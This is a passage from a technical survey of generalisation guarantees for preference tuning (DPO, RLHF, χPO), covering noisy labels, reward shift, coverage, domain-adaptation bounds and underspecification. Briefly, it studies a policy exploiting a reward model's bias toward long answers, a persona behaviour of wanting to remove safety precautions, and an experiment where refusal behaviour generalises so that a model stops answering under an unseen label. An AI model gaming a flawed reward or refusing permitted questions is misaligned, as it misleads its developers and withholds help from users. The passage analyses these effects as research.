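The predicted pattern also appears in data that break these conditions. In simulations with 512 dimensions and 200 to 2,000 examples, accuracy stayed high at larger noise rates when the clusters were tighter or there were more examples. Im and Li then fine-tuned all of Llama-3.1-8B's parameters on two behaviours from Anthropic's persona data, flipping between 0 and 50 per cent of the labels and averaging over ten runs. Accuracy stayed high up to a larger noise rate on the well-separated behaviour, a willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents that cannot communicate). On the poorly separated one, a desire to remove safety precautions, accuracy soon began to fall roughly linearly as noise increased.

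They repeated the test on two other models:

| Model | Separation, safety precautions | Separation, acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

The instruction-tuned model resisted noise best on both behaviours and the 3B model worst, which is consistent with their separations. But these models also differ in size and earlier training, and the comparison covers only two behaviours. Im and Li suggest measuring the separation before training and choosing a noise-robust method if it is low. The measurement takes little compute, and the advice seems sensible even without the theorem.

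Population risk counts errors against the correct labels, so this is already a small step away from the training distribution. The step is easy because random flips at a rate below one half leave the majority label correct. Im and Li expect the theorem to hold with the average error rate when some examples are more likely to be mislabelled than others, but only if the error rate is unrelated to the prompt's embedding. Systematic errors are harder to handle, because if labellers usually get one kind of prompt wrong, more data of that kind will teach the model their mistake.

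### A reward model and a policy that moves away from it

In RLHF, the policy's responses also drift away from those that trained the reward model. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the resulting error. They compare the objective that developers measure, which is the learned reward minus an estimated penalty for leaving the reference model, with the objective under the true reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. For n prompts and K sampled responses to each, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

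(1 + 2βT) · ( √(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK)) ) + C·√L + β·E[ (|ℓ| − T)₊ ]

Here ℓ is the log ratio log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), and (|ℓ| − T)₊ is the amount by which |ℓ| exceeds a threshold T, or zero if it does not.

The long product at the front is sampling error. It comes to 0.044 with 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.1, T = 5 and δ = 0.05. Adding prompts shrinks it towards zero. Adding responses to the same prompts helps less, because part of the error depends only on n.

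The last term comes from clipping. A few responses have very large log ratios, which make the estimated penalty unstable, so developers often clip every ratio at ±T. Clipping changes the objective, which introduces an error that more data can't remove. Raising T reduces this error but increases the sampling error. The bound is smallest when T clips a particular share of the responses, about 4.4 per cent in this example, and that share falls as the sample grows.

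The middle term, C·√L, measures reward shift. L is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution it trained on, and C is a coverage coefficient:

C² = E[ (probability now / probability in the reward model's data)² ]

with the average taken over the reward model's data. C is 1 when nothing has moved.

Suppose the prompts stay the same and 1 per cent of the reference model's answers are very long. The reward model has a root mean square error of 0.05, which could come entirely from an error of 0.5 on each long answer, since 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.05². If the reward model overrates long answers, as in Zhao's example of verbosity, reinforcement learning will make them more common. At β = 0.1, the best policy raises their share from 1 per cent to 90 per cent if their learned reward is 0.68 higher than that of other answers. C is then 9.0, and the bound on the reward-shift error is 9.0 × 0.05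 = 0.45. The actual error is also 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the bound is tight in this case.

The bound is weaker when users' prompts differ from the labelled ones. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of a prompt factor and a policy factor. If half of the users' prompts are of a kind that made up 5 per cent of the labelled ones, the prompt factor is 2.3. Together with the policy factor of 9.0, this raises the bound to about 1.03, which is uninformative because the reward lies between 0 and 1. If users send a kind of prompt that the labelled data never contained, C is infinite.

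C also grows very fast for long responses. It is at least e^(D/2), where D is the average log ratio between the policy and the model that produced the reward data, so at D = 10 it is at least 148. Even a typical reward error of 0.01 would then leave the bound above 1. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that developers cannot measure L directly, because pairwise labels do not reveal the true reward. The bound is therefore more useful for locating the sources of error than for certifying a model.

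The formula above applies to a policy fixed before the evaluation. Tang and colleagues also prove a PAC-Bayes version, which allows developers to choose the policy after seeing the evaluation data. It applies to a probability distribution over policies, and its sampling error grows with the distance between that distribution and one fixed in advance. For instance, picking the best of 100 saved checkpoints raises the sampling error in the example from 0.044 to about 0.066. The distance does not affect the reward shift and clipping errors, which depend on the policies developers choose but not on how they choose them.

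### Responses that no one compared

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that it has a similar weakness. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF. Their theorem states that every policy PPO can reach by optimizing a reward model fitted to a dataset also minimizes the DPO loss on that dataset, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimize this loss.

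One half of the proof uses the formula that links rewards to optimal policies. Take a reward model that fits the comparisons as well as possible, and work out its best policy. Substituting that policy into the DPO loss gives back the reward model's own loss, which is the lowest possible. For the other half, Xu and colleagues use the extreme case that Zeng and colleagues also report, with these probabilities:

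| | Response 1 (preferred) | Response 2 (rejected) | Response 3 (never compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a and b are the tuned probabilities of responses 1 and 2, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is lowest whenever b = 0.

The example depends on the zero in the top row. A language model gives every response some probability. The difference between the two sets of solutions then disappears, as long as the reward model can assign any score to any response. Suppose the reference model gives response 3 a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest evenly. At β = 0.1, a reward model that overrates response 3 by 0.61 relative to response 1 will lead PPO to make response 3 nine times as likely as response 1, just as in the DPO row. So the theorem does not show that PPO is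 safe from uncovered responses.

In practice, PPO differs from DPO because it samples from the current policy during training, so once response 3 becomes common, the reward model scores it and the penalty applies to it. The DPO loss contains only the two compared responses. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses, using preference data that covered only some prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated uncovered responses too, but PPO kept their probabilities low.

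Xu and colleagues also tuned Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset that rates helpfulness and safety separately. The reference model, trained on Alpaca, an unrelated instruction dataset, gave safe answers 41.6 per cent of the time. DPO raised this to 55.4 per cent and PPO to 99.5 per cent. When they first trained the reference model on safe responses from SafeRLHF, DPO reached 71.8 per cent. Repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own responses, labelled by a learned reward model, raised this to 99.9 per cent, though the answers were still less helpful than PPO's.

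These gains are consistent with the coverage explanation, but coverage may not be their only cause. Training the reference model on safe responses teaches safety as well as reducing the mismatch. Dropping pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and then pairs in which both were safe, also raised DPO's safety rate from 71.8 to 95.8 per cent, without any new responses. Fresh responses were not enough on APPS, a set of programming problems. Repeated DPO used the model's own programs, which test cases labelled almost perfectly, but it lowered Code Llama 34B's success on introductory problems from 38.6 to 34.2 per cent, while PPO raised it to 44.4 per cent.

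### Pessimism where the data are thin

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) studies how much coverage a method needs. It measures how well the reference model's responses cover a policy π by the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the policy's own responses. When the prompts stay the same and the reward data come from the reference model, this average is the square of Tang and colleagues' C.

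In the example with long answers, a policy that makes 5 per cent of its answers long has a coefficient of 1.16, and a policy that always gives long answers has a coefficient of 100. Even if the 5 per cent policy is the one worth finding, the known guarantees for DPO require enough data for a coefficient of 100, because they depend on the worst-covered policy that training might output. Theorists call this requirement all-policy coverage. Under single-policy coverage, the data need only cover the policy worth finding.

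Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset, has a standard way to get by with less coverage. It is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the least favourable view that the data allow. Applying it to language models is difficult because the uncertainty is hard to compute. Huang and colleagues get around this with a method called χPO, which replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss by

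φ(z) = z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)

and clips the resulting margin. The extra z corresponds to a penalty on the χ² divergence, which is the coverage coefficient up to a shift and a scale factor. A policy therefore pays directly for moving to responses that are rare in the data.

This small change to the formula has a large effect. At β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.68 in learned reward raised the share of long answers from 1 to 90 per cent under the usual penalty. Under χPO's penalty, the same advantage raises it to about 6 per cent. For rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy under the usual penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at this β. With χPO the limit is roughly 1 + 1/β, or 11.

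If developers choose β well, the policy that χPO learns falls short of any comparison policy π* by at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √( C* · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

where C* is the coverage coefficient of π*, n the number of preference pairs, |Π| the number of candidate policies, R the largest true reward and V a limit on the implicit reward margins. Only the coverage of π* appears. Huang and colleagues also construct a problem in which DPO's shortfall decreases only as 1/log n for every choice of β, while χPO's decreases as 1/√n. To halve its error, DPO has to square the number of examples, while χPO needs four times as many.

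The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, responses sampled from the reference model, and a model class that contains the ideal penalized policy. The factor e^(2R) is enormous if rewards range widely, and the best β depends on C*, which developers do not know. A β chosen without C* still works, but the error is then proportional to C* instead of its square root.

In a small test on summaries of Reddit posts, χPO had these win rates against DPO's, in per cent:

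| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting (the top row), the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage appears when β is small or training is long, which is when, in theory, DPO should drift furthest from its data. A developer who already tunes DPO carefully would gain less than one might expect from the theorem.

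### When a low loss guarantees nothing

All of these methods minimize a smooth loss instead of the quantity of interest, the share of pairs that the model ranks wrongly. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove that, for a broad class of models, coming close to the lowest possible loss gives no useful guarantee of few ranking errors.

The result requires three things of the class of scoring functions. For any pair, some function in the class must rank it correctly. The class must include the function that scores every response zero. For every positive number, however small, there must also be a prompt and two different responses whose scores differ by less than that number under every function in the class. Mohri and Zhong call the third condition equicontinuity, in a weaker sense than usual, and give near-synonymous responses as the typical case. The guarantee must also hold for every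 possible distribution of preference pairs.

The proof uses a distribution with one pair, chosen so that no function can separate its responses by more than a small amount, such as 0.01. With the logistic loss and β = 1, the best function has a loss of about 0.688. The zero function, which in DPO is the reference model before the first update, has a loss of 0.693. It is within 0.005 of the optimum but fails to rank the pair, so its error rate is 100 per cent. Because the maximum separation can be arbitrarily small, any bound that covers all distributions must allow an error of 1.

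The theorem concerns the worst-case distribution, so it does not show that DPO fails on ordinary datasets. Im and Li's clean-label guarantee avoids that case by assuming well-separated clusters. Mohri and Zhong also prove an exception for a finite set of pairs with consistent, noise-free labels, if the model can rank all the pairs correctly and scale up its scores without limit. Scaling up can make every margin arbitrarily large, but it would also separate near-synonyms, which violates equicontinuity. The negative theorem therefore applies to models with some limit on how far they can separate similar responses. A short fine-tuning run imposes such a limit in practice, but a network with unbounded weights does not automatically satisfy the condition.

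The proposed remedy is to require a margin m by replacing the reward margin r in the loss with r − m. The resulting bound has an extra term for the model's inability to reach m. For the pair that broke the original guarantee, this term makes up nearly all of the bound: it is 0.994 when m = 1 and the greatest possible separation is 0.01. The change therefore helps models that can reach the margin but does not solve the problem for that pair.

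SA-DPO, a version of DPO that requires less of similar responses, improved results on held-out data. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, it correctly ranked 79.0 per cent of clearly different pairs, compared with 76.6 per cent for DPO, and 70.0 per cent of the most ambiguous fifth of pairs, compared with 59.0 per cent. Mohri and Zhong drew the test pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs, so these gains are in-distribution.

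### Which guarantees allow for a shift

The results differ in what may change between training and use:

| Result | New prompts | New responses | Changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Im and Li, noisy labels | No | No | Random label errors only |
| Tang and colleagues, RLHF | Yes, through the prompt factor | Yes, through the policy factor | No |
| Huang and colleagues, χPO | No | Yes, through the coverage of π* | No |
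| Mohri and Zhong, consistency | No | No | No |

Xu and colleagues' theorem describes how DPO can move to new responses on familiar prompts, but it doesn't bound how far, so it is not a guarantee. None of the results covers a population that wants the opposite of what the labellers wanted, because each assumes that the labels reflect one true standard. Distributionally robust versions of DPO address some of these differences in preference.

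Bounds that include a shift term still depend on in-distribution accuracy. In Tang and colleagues' bound, the coverage coefficient multiplies the reward model's error on its own training distribution, so the bound is only as reliable as the estimate of that error.

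## The argument for starting in distribution, and its limits

Im and Li stay in distribution because the matched setting is unsolved and solving it would give later work a basis. They also grant that unfamiliar inputs are crucial in real use. Their modest position does not imply that work on other distributions has to wait, or that solving the matched case would be enough.

The first half is hard to dispute, because real embeddings and chatbot answers are far from meeting the conditions of their theorem. Theory for unfamiliar inputs is even less developed. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) notes that statistical theory mostly assumes training and test data come from the same distribution, and that no one has a theoretical account of how language models generalize out of distribution.

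The second half needs more support than Im and Li give it, especially if it means that in-distribution guarantees are a prerequisite for everything else. The best case for that reading draws on the diagnosis of failures, a classic bound from learning theory, and the margin equation.

### Blaming the shift

A model may fail on unfamiliar inputs simply because it is a bad model. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on 128 examples from one dataset and tested it on seven others. After training on SNLI, OPT-30B got 96.1 per cent of new SNLI items right and 86.0 per cent on MNLI, a similar dataset. It got 49.7 per cent on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words, where guessing would give 50 per cent. OPT-30B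 had clearly learned the SNLI task, so its low PAWS score reflects something about PAWS. OLMo2-13B also did badly on PAWS after training on MNLI, with 54.7 per cent, but it got only 61.2 per cent on MNLI itself, so its PAWS score is weak evidence about the effect of shifting from MNLI to PAWS.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports a sharper contrast in tests of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct on curated reasoning tasks. Both models got every in-distribution item exactly right and no item right under the largest task shifts. After training at a reasoning depth of two, they also failed almost completely at depths of one and three. Depth one should be easier, so a simple lack of ability is unlikely to explain the failures.

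The low ranking accuracies that Chen and colleagues measured suggest that preference-tuned models are often closer to OLMo2-13B's position. If such a model scored 55 per cent on a new kind of prompt, that would not show that its preferences had failed to transfer.

Even if a model performs well in distribution, a lower score on a new test does not prove that it generalizes poorly, because the new test may be harder for every model. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) checked for this with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and later reproductions of it. They ran classifiers trained on ImageNet, a different collection, on the original and reproduced test sets without further training. Training on ImageNet should not favour either set, but the classifiers still did worse on the reproductions. Part of the drop previously seen in CIFAR-10 models therefore came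 from harder images. In preference learning, a model trained on pairs from the new domain could serve as a similar control.

### Source error as one term among three

The second argument comes from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models that train on a source distribution and then face a target distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the target error of a classifier h. For preference pairs, h would be a rule that looks at a prompt with two responses and picks one. If h belongs to a class H of possible rules, then

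target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ

The term D is half the HΔH-divergence. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree on source data and how often they disagree on target data. The term λ is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint rule h*, which is the rule in H with the smallest such sum.

The proof starts from the fact that h can be wrong on the target only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most D more often on the target than on the source, and they disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong. So h's target error is at most the sum of its source error, D, and h*'s errors on the source and the target.

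Suppose the source error is 0.05, D is 0.30 and λ is 0.02. The target error is at most 0.37. Eliminating the source error would lower this bound only to 0.32, while halving D would lower it to 0.22. Improving in-distribution performance helps more when the source error is high. With a source error of 0.40, the bound is 0.72, and eliminating that error would lower the bound by more than half.

Changed preferences affect the bound through λ, the joint error. If the prompts and responses stay the same but the new users want the opposite answer on 30 per cent of pairs, the divergence D is zero and λ is 0.30, because every rule is wrong about each of those pairs in one domain or the other. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds source error, divergence and joint error in many bounds, and also notes that removing the divergence may not be enough because of the joint error.

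Of the three quantities, source error is the easiest to estimate. With 2,000 held-out pairs, a standard inequality guarantees with at least 95 per cent probability that a finished model's true error is no more than 0.027 above its measured error. This requires no assumptions about clusters or embeddings. Developers can also estimate D without labels, by training a classifier to tell source data from target data, but this estimate has a weak guarantee. For a linear rule on the 4,096-dimensional embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B, with a million unlabelled examples from each domain, the theorem adds a sampling term of about 1.4. The proof is loose by a factor of two, so this term could be reduced to 0.7. Estimating λ requires labels from the target domain. The bound therefore helps show which quantities matter, but it can rarely certify a model's error on the target domain.

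An upper bound also cannot show that low source error is necessary for low target error, although *Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2014) expresses a common expectation in the field that a rule will do well on the target only if it does well on the source. For example, a reward model that is always wrong about code and always right about everything else has an error of 0.40 on a source that is 40 per cent code, but 0.02 on a target that is 2 per cent code.

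A weaker form of the expectation does follow, because nothing in the proof depends on which domain is the source. Exchanging them gives

source error of h ≤ target error of h + D + λ

If D is 0.30 and λ is 0.02, the target error can be 0.05 only if the source error is at most 0.37. As D and λ approach zero, the two errors must converge. Good in-distribution performance is therefore necessary for good performance under small shifts, but this requirement weakens as the shift grows.

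### One equation for familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Within its restrictions, the margin equation also holds for unfamiliar prompts, and a small case shows how much it can tell us about them.

Suppose there is one concept, such as risk aversion, and no noise. Half of the training prompts have the embedding b + c and the preferred answer Yes, and the other half have b − c and No, where b is again the shared component and c is the concept's direction. By symmetry, all the training margins are equal throughout training, and r denotes their common value.

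Now take a new prompt with embedding g for which Yes is the right answer. The Yes half of the data pushes its margin up in proportion to (b + c) · g, and the No half pushes it down in proportion to (b − c) · g. The shared component cancels, which leaves 2c · g. If a stands for c · g, the new prompt's component along the learned direction, its margin r̃ follows

τ dr̃/dt = 2β² σ(−r) a

Training margins follow the same equation with a = 1. Both margins start at zero, so r̃ = a · r throughout training. The table shows the point at which the training margins reach log 3, with β = 0.1.

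| Component a | Margin on the new prompt | Odds of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.10 | multiplied by 59,049 |
| 0.3 | +0.33 | multiplied by 27 |
| 0 | 0 | unchanged |
| −0.3 | −0.33 | divided by 27 |

A statement about safe investments might have a component near 1, and a statement about favourite colours a component near 0. A cautious statement worded in terms of risk, such as a preference for a dangerous operation over the greater danger of waiting, could have a negative component. The model would then learn the wrong answer from error-free training data.

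Im and Li point out that, by the end of the training run in their theorem, a pair cannot flip to favoring the preferred response if the reference model made the rejected response more than 3^(1/β) times as likely. For a new prompt, the limit is 3^(a/β). With β = 0.1 and a = 0.3, the limit falls from 59,049 to 27.

Neither more training nor more data from the same two clusters changes the sign of *a*. The error rate on a new domain depends on how *a* varies among its prompts. If *a* follows a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.3, it is negative for about 16 per cent of the prompts, and the model learns the wrong answer to all of them.

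The balance of the training data also matters. If Yes is the preferred answer for 60 per cent of the training prompts, the shared component no longer cancels. If b has length 1/2, a new prompt that contains all of b but none of c starts to drift towards Yes, whatever the right answer is, at about a twentieth of the speed of the training prompts. The shared component is probably larger in real models, which would make the drift faster.

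This is the best of the three arguments because it shows in-distribution theory yielding predictions about other distributions. But only the equation carries over. The guarantee depends on new prompts having a component *a* close to 1, as prompts from the same clusters do, and the bound on population risk doesn't help find *a* for other prompts. Under full fine-tuning, the embedding *g* also changes during training, which changes *a*.

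### Models that agree at home and differ elsewhere

Two models can satisfy the same guarantee on the training distribution and behave very differently from each other outside it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same held-out performance. It distinguishes this from structural failure, where the best predictor for the training data is necessarily a bad one for deployment. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so the best predictor for those images had to use them.

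In an underspecified problem, a predictor that works both in and out of distribution exists, but the training procedure doesn't favor it. D'Amour and colleagues tested for this by training the same model repeatedly with different random seeds. Copies with equal held-out accuracy diverged on stress tests, which probe a model with specially designed inputs, whereas a structural failure should affect every copy in the same way. They found this divergence in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

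The small case above has a version of the same problem. If we change the trained last layer in a way that affects only embeddings with a component along some direction v, perpendicular to both b and c, every margin on the training distribution stays the same. But a new prompt with a component along v can get any margin, depending on the size of the change, and no amount of in-distribution testing would reveal the change.

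Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with small language models in *Position*. They trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the data, but a model could still follow the first by adding two b's. The trained model matched the counts on 43.7 per cent of such prompts, averaged over 20 seeds. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models with an extra loss term, which encouraged matching counts on these prompts in one model and discouraged them in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but how often they matched the counts on these prompts differed widely.

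Reizinger and colleagues conclude that theorists should stop concentrating on test loss and study inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture or training method to favour some solutions over others. This is nearly the opposite of Im and Li's advice, but the two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Reizinger and colleagues are discussing pretrained models whose training and test losses are both nearly as low as possible. Preference-tuned models are in a different situation, since Chen and colleagues found that they rank even their training pairs poorly.

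Im and Li also analyse the training dynamics, not just the loss. They follow gradient flow from the reference model, where every change to the last layer is a combination of training embeddings. Training therefore never adds the change along v, and the model's behaviour in that direction stays the same as the reference model's. This is the kind of inductive bias that Reizinger and colleagues want theorists to study, and Im and Li found it through an in-distribution analysis. It is not known how far the bias persists when all the layers change, and the differences that D'Amour and colleagues found between seeds are a reason for caution.

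### How often the two accuracies rise together

Underspecification would matter less in practice if good in-distribution performance usually brought good out-of-distribution performance, and there is strong evidence that it often does. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and plotted each one's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. After a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, the points fell close to a straight line, which explained more than 97 per cent of the variation for eight of the ten shifts they summarize. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples usually moved it along the line rather than off it.

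Miller and colleagues also give a simple Gaussian model that produces such lines. With Φ⁻¹ for the probit transformation and k for a constant that depends on the shift, it predicts

Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ k · Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home)

For k = 0.7, an accuracy of 95 per cent in distribution corresponds to 87.5 per cent out of distribution, and 99 per cent corresponds to 94.8 per cent. The model loses accuracy under the shift, but by a predictable amount. Ben-David and colleagues' bound limits the size of the gap but does not imply a linear relationship. The Gaussian model predicts one, provided that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. This condition fails when someone searches for prompts on which a particular chatbot fails, because the shift then depends on the model.

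One exception to the regularity is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours. Its out-of-distribution images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95 per cent in-distribution accuracy, Miller and colleagues found accuracies at the new hospital ranging from about 50 to 95 per cent.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked more closely at the same data. They retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks, with ten seeds per network and one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern disappeared when they pooled the networks and plotted only the versions trained for ten passes, which may be why earlier studies had missed it. Four of five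 further datasets showed inverse patterns to some extent.

Their explanation is spurious features, which predict the label in the source distribution but mislead in the target distribution. They prove for linear regression that adding such a feature lowers the source loss and, if the shift is large enough, raises the target loss. More data from the same source would not help, because the feature is just as predictive in the new data.

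The margin equation shows the same conflict. Suppose the cautious statements in the training set are also longer than the reckless ones, so that the embeddings are b ± (c + 0.5s), where s is a unit vector for length, perpendicular to b and c. Training margins initially grow 25 per cent faster than they would without the length component. On a new prompt where length points the other way, with g = b + c − 0.5s, the margin grows 25 per cent more slowly. If the length component of g is below −2, the model learns the wrong answer.

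Teney and colleagues warn against choosing models by their in-distribution score, since this can discard the models that would do best on other distributions. This is a good objection to using in-distribution performance as a proxy for general performance, but a weaker one to studying the in-distribution case first, because a theory of how margins grow can also describe how a model picks up spurious features.

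Most of this evidence concerns images, and preference data could behave differently. Lin and colleagues observed that DPO's implicit reward model can fit its training set and still lose more accuracy under a shift than an explicit reward model. Boglioni and colleagues studied fine-tuned language models more generally. To control for in-distribution accuracy, they predicted each out-of-distribution score from the in-distribution score at many points during a training run, then took the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If models had one general ability to cope with unfamiliar data, a model that did better than predicted on one dataset should tend to do so on the others. Some pairs of datasets showed this pattern, others showed the reverse, and the same pair could show opposite patterns in OPT and OLMo2.

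The study covers one task and models that are now old. But its result suggests that there may be many out-of-distribution problems with little in common, rather than a single one that researchers can turn to after solving the in-distribution problem.

### Better on one set of questions, worse on the same questions

In the inverse patterns that Teney and colleagues found, in-distribution accuracy often differed only slightly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) constructs a much starker case. It uses easy multiple-choice science questions, each preceded by the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the two sets of questions are otherwise identical.

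First they fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small open model, on 1,500 written answers from two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time under either label. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 480 questions with label A, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of name.

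Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. Under label B it fell from 0.40 to zero, because the model always answered as Alice. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The pattern also appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and in tests that used two different question datasets in place of the artificial labels.

Barzdukas and colleagues explain the result with an idealized model in which the characters' behaviour is fixed and training changes only their weights in the mixture. A character gains weight if it gets more reward than the average on the training questions. They prove that every character with less than the highest reward eventually disappears. If several share the highest reward, the ones with more weight at the start increase their lead. Reward on the training distribution doesn't distinguish between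 those characters, so the model's behaviour elsewhere depends on their starting weights.

In another version, the labels were years, and repeated training on new data did not solve the problem. One character stopped answering after 2024, a second after 2025 and a third after 2026, so none answered questions from 2027. Training on questions labelled 2025 made the second character dominant, and then training on questions labelled 2026 made the third dominant. Each round raised accuracy on the year used for training, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero.

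Ben-David and colleagues' bound allows such a failure but can't be used to predict its size. Two rules with access to the label can agree on every question under A and disagree on every question under B. The divergence term D is then 1, its largest possible value, so the bound allows any error.

The experiment is clearly limited as evidence about ordinary preference fine-tuning, because Barzdukas and colleagues taught the model to refuse before the reinforcement learning began, and the reward came from an answer key, not from preference pairs. They present the result as an existence proof, and it convincingly shows that success in distribution does not guarantee success out of distribution, even when the model has all the ability it needs there. The result also illustrates the argument from diagnosis. The questions are the same under both labels, and the model answers most of them correctly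 under label A, so the label must be responsible for the failure under label B.

### What a proof, a diagnosis and an experiment each require

A developer can prove a result about a particular target distribution without an in-distribution theorem. If the bound includes a source error term, a held-out test provides a number for it. If labelled target pairs are available, no source data is needed, since 2,000 target pairs limit the target error as tightly as 2,000 source pairs limit the source error. Ben-David and colleagues also analyze the case where a developer minimizes a weighted average of target and source error. If the target has weight α, this average differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(D + λ), which in the earlier example is 0.16 at equal weights and zero at α = 1.

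We need a theory of training, not just measurements, to predict how a model will behave before anyone has trained it or on a distribution nobody has sampled. For building such a theory, Im and Li's choice to start in distribution makes good sense, because a theory that gets familiar prompts wrong is unlikely to get unfamiliar ones right, and familiar prompts are easier to check. But this order is a matter of convenience, since deriving the equation for a new prompt takes the same few lines of algebra as deriving the one for a training pair, and a theorist could have started from either.

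Diagnosing failures is the strongest reason to think in-distribution work must come first, but it requires only measuring accuracy on the training distribution. Knowing why that accuracy is high would be useful, but is not needed to attribute a failure to a distribution shift.

Experiments depend even less on theory, and some theoretical work needs their results first. The margin equation doesn't determine what components real prompts from a new domain have along the directions a model has learned. Researchers could find out by projecting the embeddings of, say, medical or legal statements onto the risk-aversion direction, predicting the sign of each margin, and then training the last layer to check. Im and Li's persona experiments already include most of what this requires, except test statements from another domain.

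## Experiments on training data and close variants of it

If a tuned model does badly on its own training pairs, either training failed or the test measures the wrong thing, since the distribution has not changed. If the input was slightly altered, the alteration could also have caused the error. The best-known experiments of both kinds date from 2023 to 2025 and used models that are now old, but researchers were still reporting some of the same problems in 2026.

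### Rankings that training leaves alone

Most open tuned models rank fewer than 60 per cent of pairs correctly, but this is weaker evidence of a training failure than it first appears. Many of the models have no documented training data, so Chen and colleagues could not tell which datasets, if any, were in distribution for them. Ranking accuracy also depended far more on the dataset than on the tuning. On HH-RLHF, Zephyr 7B ranked 46.2 per cent of test pairs correctly before DPO and 46.5 per cent after. On a synthetic dataset, with a correction for length, Llama 2 7B ranked 93.6 per cent correctly without any preference tuning, and its chat version ranked 94.5 per cent.

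For a cleaner test, Chen and colleagues ran DPO themselves on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using HH-RLHF and three runs per model, and tracked how the models ranked the training pairs. When validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. The loss still fell steadily, because training mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the models had begun to overfit.

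The reference model's starting odds explain this. Let c be the log of its odds of the rejected response against the preferred one. The tuned model ranks the pair correctly only if the reward margin is at least βc, and so only if the pair's loss is at most −log σ(βc). The reference model thus sets a fixed threshold for each pair, a decomposition that *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) also uses. The table shows the effect of this threshold at β = 0.1. Every pair starts with a loss of log 2, or 0.69.

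| Reference odds against the preferred response | Margin needed to flip the pair | Loss at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 59,049 to 1 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | 5.00 | 0.007 |

The third row is Im and Li's ceiling of 3^(1/β), the longest odds that their training run can overturn. Long responses can reach this ceiling quickly. If a model gives each extra token a probability of 37 per cent, eleven extra tokens make a response about 60,000 times less likely, which is roughly the ceiling at β = 0.1. Longer training or a smaller β raises the ceiling. At β = 0.01 it is 3^100, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

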